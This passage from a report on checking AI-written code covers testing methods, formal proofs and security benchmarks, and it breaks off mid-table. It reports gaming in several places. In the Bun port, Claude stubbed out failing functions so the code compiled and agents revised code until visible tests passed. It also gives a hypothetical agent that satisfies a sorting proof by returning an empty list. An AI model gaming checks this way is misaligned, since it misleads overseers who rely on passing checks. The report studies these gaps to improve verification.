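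For n clean trials, the bound is roughly 3 ÷ n, so 3,000 trials bring it down to 0.1%. That may still be too high for a restaurant chain that splits 10,000 bills a day, because it could get up to ten of them wrong. The faulty leap-year program fails on only 0.75% of years, so a test of 300 random years would miss the fault about 10% of the time.

The bound applies to customers only if the tests use inputs in the same proportions as customers do. Suppose the function fails only for parties of seven, which make up 3% of a restaurant's bills. If the tool draws party sizes evenly from 1 to 500, seven comes up in 0.2% of trials, and there is a 55% chance that 300 trials never include it. The tester would then report a failure rate below 1%, although the function fails on 3% of the restaurant's bills.

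Retries weaken this evidence too. If the true failure rate is 1%, twenty runs of 300 new trials each have about a 63% chance of including at least one run with no failures, so a team should count all the runs.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks how well a program's tests detect faults. A tool makes a small deliberate change to the code, called a mutation, and runs the tests. If a test fails, it has caught the mutation. If they all pass, the mutation has survived, and the developer has an example of a fault that the tests would miss. The tool reports the survivors and usually the share of mutations that the tests caught. A test that fails before a bug fix and passes afterward has in effect caught one mutation, the original bug.

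Suppose the agent corrects its function. The new version rounds every share down, then adds the leftover cents one at a time to the first few people's shares. Here are the results of the original test and the two rules on this version and three mutations of it:

| Version | $90 among 3 gives $30 each | Shares add up to the total | Shares differ by at most a cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected function | Pass | Pass | Pass |
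| Nobody pays the leftover cents | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The first person pays all the leftover cents | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Everyone always pays $30 | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The original test misses all three mutations. The mutation that charges the first person all the leftover cents still splits $100 among 3 people correctly, because only one cent is left over. Splitting $100 among 7 leaves four cents, so the first person pays $14.32 and the others $14.28.

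Somebody has to review the surviving mutations, because not every one reveals a gap in the tests. A mutation that gives the extra cents to the last few people instead of the first few breaks no requirement. Some mutations don't change the results at all, so no test could catch them.

A high score doesn't show that the program is right, either. If an agent generated tests by running the faulty rounding function and recording its outputs as the expected answers, those tests would catch many mutations of the function, but they would also reject the correct version. Mutation testing is most useful when someone has checked the expected answers separately. Developers can also aim it at particular kinds of fault, as Meta has done with privacy faults.

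Agents' tests can miss even very crude mutations. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that includes 90 tasks in which an agent has to write tests for existing code. The benchmark runs the agent's tests on the working code, then replaces the relevant code with a stub that does nothing and runs them again. The tests should pass the first time and fail the second.

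One task concerned paperless-ngx, a document manager that can also process incoming email. The mutation replaced the whole body of the function `handle_mail_rule` with `return 0`. GPT-5.4 had chosen to test what happens when the program has already seen all the messages. Its test checked that the function returned 0, that the program had made no calls to change anything, and that two messages were still in the mailbox. All three were also true when the function did nothing, so the test passed. This is like testing the bill function only with a bill of $0.

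The reference tests used cases in which the function had to change something. For example, the mailbox had to shrink from three messages to one after one rule ran, so a stub would fail. GPT-5.4's test still had some value, since it could catch a version that processes old messages twice, but it needed to be paired with a test of this kind.

Raghavendra and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly in the best models' failures. The agents wrote plenty of tests, but the tests checked conditions that were too weak to distinguish working code from broken code. The agents also rarely tested what a function should not do or should leave unchanged. GPT-5.4 completed 44% of the test-writing tasks, which also required it to cover every case on an expert's list. Newer models probably do better, because scores on a subset of tasks rose with each release of Claude Opus from 4.1 to 4.7. Passing this mutation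 check is a low bar, though, because tests that fail when a function is missing may still pass when the function has a subtle fault.

### Differential testing

In differential testing, a tool runs two programs that should behave alike on the same inputs and reports where their outputs differ. Nobody has to work out the expected answers, because one of the programs, the reference, supplies them. If a restaurant already has a reliable bill splitter, the tool can compare it with the agent's version on a million bills.

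If both programs make the same rounding error, they will both produce $99.99 and the comparison won't catch the error. Their results can also differ when both are right, for instance if the old program charges the extra cent to the first person and the new one charges it to the last. The tester could allow for this by sorting the shares before comparing them, but only after deciding that the order doesn't matter.

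That decision can be hard on larger programs. Wu and colleagues discuss a study, PatchDiff, that compared 877 agent-written patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests with the official fixes. It found suspicious differences in 260 of them, including 215 that the developers' full test suites had not exposed. The researchers inspected 77 of the suspicious patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not tell whether the difference mattered in the other 51.

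The reference fix can also be at fault. In an earlier study of Java programs, also covered in Wu and colleagues' review, generated tests showed that 16 patches people had labelled correct behaved differently from the developers' fixes. Ten of those patches were wrong. The other six were false alarms, caused by factors such as invalid inputs and quirks in the developers' code.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, try to avoid penalising legitimate differences from the official fix by taking the requirements from the request and using the fix only to check the tests. An agent lists the requirements, looks for any that the patch may not meet, and writes a test for each suspected fault. The test counts only if the official fix passes it and the patch fails it. A second agent then judges, without using the official fix, whether the request requires the tested behaviour.

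They applied this in October 2026 to 4,487 pieces of work by recent models that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. Their system found a violated requirement in 1,545 of them, or 34.4%. In one of these, the model had to make compressed data smaller than an earlier version, and the benchmark's tests compared only the lengths. If the new data wasn't smaller, the model's code cut off the end, which made the file unreadable. A property-based test that decompressed the file and compared it with the original would have caught this.

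The rate varied from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on a set of very long tasks, though only 28 passing attempts came from that set. The 7.6% is close to the rough 8% estimate for indisputably wrong patches on that benchmark, but the two figures come from different agents and methods. The totals also depend heavily on how strictly the system interprets a request. In a cheaper version, Yao and colleagues reused tests from one attempt on all other attempts at the same task. On three of the benchmarks, this version rejected 1,863 attempts, of which the more careful audit had rejected only 49%. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague requests.

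### Agents that audit test suites

Such disagreements are easier to settle in programming contests, because each problem has a precise statement and many people have already solved it. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (August 2026), Xie, Xie and colleagues used contest problems to look for wrong solutions that the contest site AtCoder had accepted. They gave coding agents each problem's statement and one correct human-written solution. The agents wrote up to 50 test inputs per problem, without seeing the official tests or the solutions under audit.

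Suppose an accepted solution crashes on one of these inputs, or gives a different answer from eight other accepted solutions. The researchers need to rule out several other explanations before they can call it wrong:

1. They run the solution again to make sure that the failure is repeatable.
2. A checking program confirms that the input is valid. A model wrote this program from the problem statement alone, without seeing the inputs that it would judge. A bill splitter that crashes when zero people share a bill isn't necessarily faulty, because the specification may rule out that case.
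3. A larger group of accepted solutions votes on the answer, in case the eight are wrong. If there is still a dispute, a slow program that tries every possibility can settle it.
4. They discard differences that are due only to harmless rounding.

The agent that used GPT-5.4 initially exposed 746 accepted solutions that the official tests had not marked as wrong or crashing. These checks reduced the number as follows:

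| Stage | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Initial findings | 746 |
| Official tests had caught them for running too slowly | −10 |
| Failure was not repeatable | −7 |
| Larger group of solutions outvoted the eight | −125 |
| Harmless rounding differences | −15 |
| Certified as wrong | 589 |

The 589 solutions are 2.9% of the 20,375 accepted solutions in the audit. Four other agents brought the total to 906, or 4.4%. Other accepted solutions may have faults that no agent found.

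Tiny inputs are enough to expose many of the faults. One program that looked for repeats in a string returned 0 for "aa" instead of 1. Another, given 3, returned 3 instead of 2, and a third crashed on "3 2 2". These inputs are easy to write by hand, but the people who wrote the official tests had apparently not thought of them.

Of the 125 findings that the larger vote overturned, 123 came from a single problem on which the eight reference solutions disagreed with the other accepted solutions, so agreement among eight programs by different people was not enough. Checking the inputs mattered even more. Across the five agents, Xie and colleagues discarded 1,094 solutions that had failed only on invalid inputs, more than the 906 they certified. If they had treated every crash as a bug, most of the solutions they flagged would have been flagged by mistake.

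The agents' choice of inputs also helped. Their tests caught between 91.9% and 93.2% of 26,682 solutions with known bugs, compared with 82.7% for the same number of random inputs. The official tests caught slightly more (93.6%), so the agents' tests are a useful addition but not a replacement. The method also depends on having many accepted solutions and a single right answer for each input, which most software projects don't have.

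### Conformance suites and the Bun port

A conformance suite is a set of tests that can be run on any finished program meant to do a particular job, whatever programming language it is written in. For bill splitting, a trade body might publish a hundred bills with the correct shares. But if every bill were in dollars, a program could pass all the tests and still charge people fractions of a yen, even though there is no coin smaller than one yen.

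Such a suite works best for a port, in which someone rewrites a working program in another language. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner ported Bun, a program he created for running and managing JavaScript code, from Zig to Rust. He wanted Rust because its compiler rejects many kinds of memory error that kept crashing Bun. Sumner (2026) describes the project in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used an early version of its Claude Fable 5 model, so he has an interest in the port's success.

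The old version of Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. About 64 copies of Claude at a time translated it, and Sumner merged the result after 11 days. He read parts of the new code side by side with the original, but he could not have carefully read the whole change, which was over a million lines long. As Willison (2026) points out, it was crucial that Bun's tests were in TypeScript. They run on Bun and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so they could serve as a conformance suite for the new version.

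On one Linux system, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make 1.39 million checks. Sumner says he neither skipped nor deleted any tests, confirmed by hand that they were running, and merged only after they all passed on six platforms. Because the new program had to behave the same way as the old one, he could also consult the old one to answer almost any question about what the new one should do. Most new features have neither a test suite like this nor an old program to compare against.

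However, the agents could see the tests and kept revising the code until it passed, which can raise the share of wrong work that passes. Signs of this appeared earlier, when Sumner asked for code that compiled and Claude replaced the functions that didn't compile with stubs. He then told other copies of Claude, which reviewed every change, to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it. A pass on 60,000 varied tests would be hard to fake, but a hidden set of tests would have been stronger evidence.

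By 8 July, people had found 19 faults that the port had introduced, all of which the team had fixed. Sumner explains four of them. The last column below suggests a check that could have exposed each one:

| Fault in the port | Effect | Check that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging check also did necessary work, and the finished version of the program omits such checks | Live updates failed in some web projects | Testing this case on the finished version |
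| Some text-reading code could not handle an odd number of bytes | Bun crashed where the old version returned text | Comparing the two versions on random inputs |
| A temporary size limit of 64 stayed in the code, where the old limit was 2,048 | Bun crashed on some large projects | Testing a very large project |
| Code for coloured text misread part of a package name's formatting | The screen showed "oxfmtr" instead of "oxfmt" | Looking at the screen |

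More than a million checks missed all four, including one that a screenshot would have revealed. If the checks had been random samples of real use, passing them all would have implied a failure rate below about three in a million. But developers had chosen the checks to cover problems they knew about, so the size of the suite doesn't support such a bound.

The suite also missed bugs that were already in Bun. The new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release, which had presumably passed much the same tests. One leaked about 3 megabytes of memory every time Bun packaged a project. In at least one case, the suite was too strict. A test required Bun to give an error on a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, but the new version used less memory and could read the file, so the test failed.

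After the merge, the team began feeding generated inputs to the parts of Bun that read code and data files. This method, called fuzzing, needs no expected answers if the team is only checking for crashes. After 100 billion runs, it had led to about 15 fixes. It's a good way to find rare faults, but it can't show how often Bun fails for ordinary users, because their files look nothing like the generated ones.

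The 19 faults are only those found in the first eight weeks, when relatively few projects used the port. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had included it since 17 June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". But Claude Code is one program and probably uses only some of Bun's features. On 19 July, Willison (2026) found that other developers could get the Rust version only as a preview and the latest full release was still the Zig version from May. A full release of the port would expose it to many more projects, and probably to more cases that the suite doesn't cover.

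## Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every input, while even 100 billion fuzzing runs cover only the inputs the tool generated. For the corrected bill splitter, the equation T = nm + k shows that the shares add up to the total for any bill and any number of people. But people make mistakes in algebra, and a proof about a real program can run to thousands of lines. A program called a proof checker can check such proofs mechanically.

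### How a proof checker works

The checker takes a formal statement and a proof, both written in a language with exact rules. It rejects the proof if any step does not follow from definitions, axioms (basic assumptions) or earlier steps. In Lean, a widely used proof language, a small program called the kernel performs the final check. An agent can find its proof by any method, including guesswork, because the user only has to trust the kernel. To guard against a bug in the kernel, the user can run the same proof through a second checker written by different programmers.

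Epoch AI uses machine-checked proofs in a benchmark of open mathematical problems, where a model must prove either a conjecture or its negation in Lean. It chose this method because other ways of checking solutions to research problems accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones.

Requiring authors to supply evidence for their work is older than AI agents. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes a way to safely run a program from an untrusted supplier. The recipient publishes a safety rule, such as that a program may read only its own part of the computer's memory. The supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys the rule, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. If someone alters the program in transit, the proof will normally fail the check. If it still passes, the altered program also obeys the rule, though it may no longer do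 anything useful.

*Certifying Algorithms*, a 2011 survey by McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, covers programs that return each answer with something that makes it easy to check. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21, and also returns the multipliers −3 and 7. The user can check that 21 divides both numbers and that:

−3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21

If a program reports that 21 is the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, a reader can check that 21 divides both numbers and that 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide the left-hand side of that equation, so it divides 21 and cannot be larger than 21. This arithmetic proves the answer correct, however the program found it. It doesn't show that the program will be right next time, but a proof that the program itself is correct would.

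### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. Suppose a team asks an agent for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and for a proof that the output is sorted. Formally, no item in the output may be larger than an item that comes after it. The agent delivers a function that always returns an empty list. An empty list has no two items to compare, so it satisfies the rule, and the checker correctly accepts the proof.

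The team then adds that the output must contain the same items as the input. Here is how several outputs for the list 3, 1, 3 fare under the original rule and two versions of the new one:

| Output | Sorted | Same values | Same values, each as many times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3, 1, 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

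If "the same items" means only the same values, a sorting function that drops duplicates still satisfies the specification. If the rule also requires each value to occur as often in the output as in the input, only one output is possible for any list of numbers, so the agent can't exploit the wording to return a wrong one. A function that tries every possible order until it finds a sorted one satisfies both rules but can be extremely slow, because a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 billion billion orders. If the shop sorts invoices by date instead, the rules allow two invoices from the same day to appear in either order.

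Gaps like these are harder to see in advanced work. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LeanReviewBench*, describe one in a theorem from FormalSLT, a Lean project on statistical learning. The theorem concerns a running total of random amounts, such as someone's winnings from a series of fair bets. A bet is fair if its expected value is zero, given everything known beforehand. But the Lean version also treated each result as known before the bet. A known amount with an expected value of zero must be zero, so the theorem applied only to bets in which no money changed hands. The developers made each result known one step later, in a change whose title began "Fix vacuity".

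### What else a proof leaves open

The statement is the largest gap but not the only one. The sorting function could also go wrong in these ways:

| Gap | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Added assumption | The theorem assumes that the input is already sorted, so returning it unchanged is enough | Read every assumption in the final statement |
| Unproved part | A placeholder stands in for the proof that the items are the same | List everything the proof depends on |
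| Surrounding code | The function sorts correctly, but the web page displays the unsorted list | Test the finished program |
| Compiler or hardware | The machine runs something other than what the proof describes | Test on the real machine |

An agent may add an assumption because it cannot finish the proof without one. *KAPPA* (2026), a system for checking the proofs in statistics papers, labels a result "verified conditionally" if its proof assumes other facts, and lists each fact with the step that uses it. The label stays even after a person has checked those facts. An unconditional verdict requires, among other things, an unchanged statement, no placeholders and only Lean's three standard axioms.

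In Lean, the placeholder `sorry` lets a file compile while part of a proof is missing. Having Lean list what the proof depends on is much more reliable than searching the files for that word, since the gap may be in another file. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, describes its own text scans as "not a proof checker". When someone submits a proof, its platform builds the theorem from its own stored copy of the statement, so the submitter cannot swap in an easier one. The platform allows only the three standard axioms and runs each check in a fresh container without network access.

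### Agents that write verified programs

Lean can express programs as well as mathematics. Dafny and Verus are mainly for programs, and Verus works with Rust code. Both use an automatic solver to fill in much of the proof. This saves effort, but the solver is much larger than Lean's kernel, so the user has to trust more code.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested how often language models could produce work that these systems accept. "Vericoding" means writing a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification.

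| Task | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding missing proof hints to 782 Dafny programs | 89.2% | 96.8% |
| Writing verified programs in Dafny, 157 tasks | 76.4% | 87.3% |
| Writing verified programs for the same collection in Verus | 30.7% | 46.8% |
| Writing verified programs in Lean, 4,006 tasks | 38.0% | 41.8% |

The rate in the first row is high partly because the program already existed and the model only had to help the solver verify it. The Lean tasks come from a different collection, so their rate isn't directly comparable with the others. Giving the models a plain-language description alongside the formal specification did not help overall, and GPT-5's rate fell from 76.4% to 68.8% in Dafny and from 30.7% to 22.4% in Verus.

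These models date from 2025, and current ones probably do much better, as results in research mathematics suggest. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) formalises the statements of 50 theorems from a leading journal, and by 2 October 2026 a system called Axiom Prover had proved 40 of them in Lean.

A 30.7% success rate on proofs also differs from the same rate on tests because the proof checker rejects the failures. A team can therefore try several models and keep whatever passes, as long as the specification is right. If the specification wrongly accepts an empty list, more attempts make it more likely that an agent will return one and pass.

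### How often the formal statement is wrong

Success rates for vericoding count accepted proofs, so they don't measure how many of the specifications matched their authors' intent. The clearest figures on such mismatches come from mathematics, and they show that careful people often get formal statements wrong.

For the *Annals* dataset, people wrote and reviewed all 50 statements by hand. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors, and checked the findings themselves. Eleven statements misrepresented the source paper. In seven other cases, the paper itself had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem is false. The dataset's creators fixed the problems before release. They also report that FormalConjectures, a repository of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections to misstatements, or about one for every seven statements.

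*Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that turns whole research papers into Lean. Four experts compared its output with the 20 original papers and found that 473 of 494 statements were faithful. The other 21 statements were unfaithful, but Lean still accepted complete proofs of them. The experts reviewed the statements after the proving stage, which was sensible because the system could revise a statement while trying to prove it.

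Language models can do some of this reviewing. Qiu and colleagues gave six models 197 formal statements from real Lean projects, of which 110 did not match the mathematics they were supposed to express. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% of the statements correctly. Its published scores imply that it caught 92 of the 110 mismatches and wrongly flagged 16 of the 87 faithful statements, so it was about five times as likely to approve a faithful statement as a mismatched one. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because GPT-6 Astra, from the same company, proposed the reference labels and people reviewed only the uncertain ones.

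A reviewer with those error rates would still be useful on the *Paper2Lean* statements. It would flag about 105 of the 494, including 18 of the 21 bad ones. An expert could then read only the flagged statements, but would miss about three errors.

*OpenFrontiers* uses two AI reviewers for each statement. One compares the statement with its source clause by clause, and the other looks for a loophole that makes it easy to prove or refute. A team can check a program's specification in the same way by asking a separate agent for the simplest program that satisfies it. In the sorting example, the agent would probably write a program that always returns the empty list.

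### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results and came from roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was sharing Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and would add more.

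Estimates of the machine-checked share depend on whether one counts solved problems or main results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) put it at 127 of the 372 solved problems, or 34%. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported the repository's own figure, about 42% of the main results. Later additions may account for some of the difference.

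A Lean file in the repository doesn't necessarily cover the manuscript's main claim. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined 38 of the families and labelled 19 as having a formal version of the headline result. In one of these, the initial examination found that the formal statement covered only a symmetric special case. In another family, Lean files accompanied four of nine manuscripts and covered only supporting lemmas. These labels are based on reading the files, which doesn't establish that the proofs compile. For *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compiled 96 projects from OpenAI's library to study the structure of their proofs. An outsider could compile these proofs, which is an advantage over a demonstration, but compiling a proof doesn't check whether its statement matches the manuscript.

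OpenAI acknowledged that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors and promised quick corrections, some of which it had to make within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the problem, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says its own audit found it.

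None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). This is what one would expect, since a checker would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. But it's weak evidence that the formalised results are more reliable, because a single error caused all three withdrawals and more than half of the results had no Lean proof.

More errors are likely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing papers, found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, some of which may belong to the October release. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal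 review had missed, but the main conclusions still held. OSVerify also found an error in a draft by other mathematicians after twelve rounds of checks with other AI models had found none.

A Lean proof of the main theorem doesn't rule out mistakes in the written paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example. Someone wants to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but wrongly factors it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the original expression is 1 and the factored one is −1, so the proof fails. When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to write this proof in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. This proves the theorem, but the user's own proof is still wrong.

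Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the Lean version needs m + 5 and so proves less. The researchers don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that no algorithm could guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, though people can still check a particular translation. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen says he thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

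Readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof once they have checked its statement. A mathematician who wants to use the paper's lemma needs a separate proof of the stronger bound, because the Lean code doesn't prove it.

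## Checking security and privacy

A proof covers only the property that somebody stated, and people who ask for an app rarely state what it must never do. Most security and privacy requirements are unstated prohibitions of this kind. For example, a shop that orders a button for downloading invoices doesn't think to add that customers must not be able to download each other's invoices.

### What must never happen

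Suppose someone asks an agent for a notes app. The functional claim is that users can save a note and read it later, and one successful example is reasonable evidence for it. The security claim covers every user and every request:

for every account a, every note n and every request: if the reply to a contains n, then a owns n or the owner has shared n with a

In a demonstration, the app's author logs in and opens her own note. She owns the note, so showing it to her is correct whether or not the app blocks other users from reading it. Apps with and without this protection pass the demonstration equally often, so its likelihood ratio for the security claim is 1, and repeating it adds no evidence.

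Random testing is also less reassuring here than it was for the bill splitter, because an attacker doesn't choose requests at random. If one request in a billion returns another person's notes, an attacker can search for that request and keep using it.

### The two-account test

Anna wrote the app, and her page correctly lists only her own notes. In many apps of this kind, the browser sends a request directly to the database for "notes whose owner is Anna", and anyone who knows how to edit a request can remove that condition. If the database has no rule limiting who can read each note, it then returns everybody's notes.

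A tester can expose this with two ordinary accounts, Anna's and Ben's:

1. Anna saves a note with a phrase that appears nowhere else, such as "copper walrus 4417". Ben saves a note with a different phrase. The tester writes down the number of each note.
2. The tester uses Ben's login to request Ben's own note. This has to work, because otherwise a server that refuses every request would pass the test.
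3. Still as Ben, the tester requests Anna's note by its number, asks for the full list of notes, and tries to change and delete Anna's note. These requests go straight to the server, since the page has no buttons for them.
4. Anna logs in and checks that her note is still there and unchanged. The server may have reported a refusal and deleted the note anyway.
5. The tester swaps the accounts, then repeats the requests without logging in.

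| Request | Correct app | No protection | Only reading protected | Server refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna opens her own note | Works | Works | Works | Refused |
| Ben opens his own note | Works | Works | Works | Refused |
| Ben opens Anna's note | Refused | Works | Refused | Refused |
| Ben deletes Anna's note | Refused | Works | Works | Refused |

The unprotected app lacks an access rule inside the database. PostgreSQL, a common database, offers row-level security, which checks a condition on each row before returning or changing it. For the notes table, the condition is that the row's owner must match the logged-in account. If Ben then requests every note, he receives only his own, whatever his browser sends.

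Reviewers find omissions, such as a missing rule, especially hard to notice. The two-account test doesn't depend on anyone noticing them, but it covers only the requests the tester sends. An app with 12 tables and four operations (reading, adding, changing and deleting) needs 48 requests in each direction. A script can send them all and search every reply to Ben, including exports, search results and error messages, for Anna's phrase, so the tester doesn't have to guess where a leak might be.

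### Apps that exposed their data

In March 2025, Matt Palmer found this fault in apps built with Lovable, a service that creates web apps from plain-language descriptions. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) explains that Lovable's apps ran mostly in the browser and relied on outside services for login and storage. The database rules often didn't match the controls on the page, so an attacker could bypass the page and access the database directly. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) adds that an attacker needed only the app's public key, which carries no special privileges. Some projects also let strangers write data.

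The public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-48757. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the entry in the US government's database, marks it as disputed because Lovable holds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. Lovable's objection is about who should have written the rules, not whether strangers could read the tables. A customer who describes an app in plain language may never have heard of row-level security, and a working app gives no sign that the rules are missing.

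A rule can also exist and protect nothing, for example if its condition is always true. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* attributes the problem to weak rules as well as missing ones, and faults the platform for insecure defaults and for not checking what the rules allowed. The two-account test checks what the rules allow by testing who receives the data, regardless of how the rules are written.

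An app can also expose data simply because nobody changed its default privacy setting. In May 2026, the security company Red Access reported finding 380,000 publicly accessible assets built with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), some of these tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting, and search engines had indexed many of the apps. Axios verified several cases, including a shipping company's app that showed which vessels were going to which ports.

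The 5,000 are about 1.3% of the 380,000 that Red Access found, but this isn't the share of AI-built apps that are insecure. Many of the 380,000 are probably public on purpose, and Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* (2026) describes them as applications "and other assets", so not all of them are apps. The survey covers only what anyone could open, so an app with a login page but no row-level rules might not be among the 5,000. Red Access also stands to gain sales from worried companies. Still, opening an app's address in a browser that isn't logged in takes a few seconds and is the simplest check that follows from the survey.

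### Code that works and code that is also secure

Two benchmarks measure how often working code is insecure by scoring function and security separately. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) has models write the server side of 28 small web applications in each of 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. The benchmark starts each application, tests its functions, and then attacks it. For example, a functional test sends "3 + 4 - 2" to a calculator application and checks that the answer is 5, while an attack sends a programming command in place of the sum. A calculator that runs the command is insecure, even if it passes the functional test.

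In the 2025 results, the best model wrote a correct and secure application in 35% of tasks, and the attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 56.1%. But a program may have withstood the attacks only because the experts who wrote them missed the right one. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler et al., 2025) used a system based on GPT-5 to write new attacks for the same applications. These matched or outdid the experts' attacks, so the published rates of secure code are too high. To guard against false alarms, the system kept an attack only if it succeeded against a vulnerable version of a program and failed against a repaired one.

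*BaxBench* applications are small and written from scratch. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on adding features to large existing projects. Its benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks, each based on a feature that programmers originally wrote with a security flaw that was later fixed. The agent receives the project with that feature removed and has to write it again, without being told about the flaw. Functional tests check whether the new feature works, and hidden security tests, mostly from the original repair, check whether the flaw has returned.

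The best agent, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote a working feature in 57.0% of tasks and one that was also secure in 11.8%, so 79% of its working features were insecure. In one of these, Django's function for checking passwords, the agent's code returned immediately if an account had no usable password, which made the reply measurably faster than for a username that didn't exist. Someone watching a login wouldn't notice the difference, but an attacker could time the replies to learn which usernames were real, then target those people.

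Endor Labs, a company that sells software security tools, has repeated the benchmark with newer models. The first two rows below come from the company's *AI Code Security Benchmark*, and the others come from two September 2026 posts by Compagna, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*. The last column is the share of working features that failed the security tests.

| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure, of those that work |
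|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 86% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 86% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 67% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

The share of features that are secure has more than tripled since Endor Labs tested Opus 4.6 in March 2026, so older figures badly understate how secure current models' code is. But even with the best models, more than half of the working features on these tasks had the old flaw or a similar one.

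These figures don't measure the rate of these flaws in ordinary programming, because every task comes from a feature that human programmers got wrong the first time. The benchmark also can't show whether agents are worse than people, since by design the original human version always fails. It does show that functional tests are nearly useless for finding these flaws, because the flawed human version passed all of them.

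Endor Labs also removes credit when it concludes that an agent copied or remembered the published repair. Without this deduction, Opus 5 would have scored 92.2% for working features and 46.4% for secure ones. A remembered repair protects users just as well, but an agent can't remember the repair for a company's private code, so the scores after the deduction are the better guide for private code.

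Fable 5.1 avoided such a flaw when it successfully made the error log of Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, available at a web address. The original version served the log as an ordinary file, which anyone on the network could read. The agent read the code that serves files, realised that this route skipped the login check, and used a route that required a login. A logged-in user would see the same log either way, so a screenshot taken while logged in would not reveal the flaw.

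### Telling the agent what to prevent

Perhaps the agents know how to write secure code but don't realize that a task requires it. Benchmark results differ on how much of the insecure code this explains. When the prompt named the weaknesses that *BaxBench* would test, Opus 4.5's score rose from 56.1% to 68.6%. When Zhao and colleagues named the type of flaw in each SusVibes task, the share of secure features rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. The second experiment used an older model and much larger projects, where an agent may know the danger but not find the right place to deal with it.

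Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, tried a more realistic kind of help. A tool selected general security requirements from the description of each task, without access to the tests. Opus 4.5 then wrote one solution for each of the 28 *BaxBench* applications in a single framework:

| What the model received | Applications that worked | Worked and resisted every attack | Security tests incomplete |
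|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 26 | 17 | 5 |
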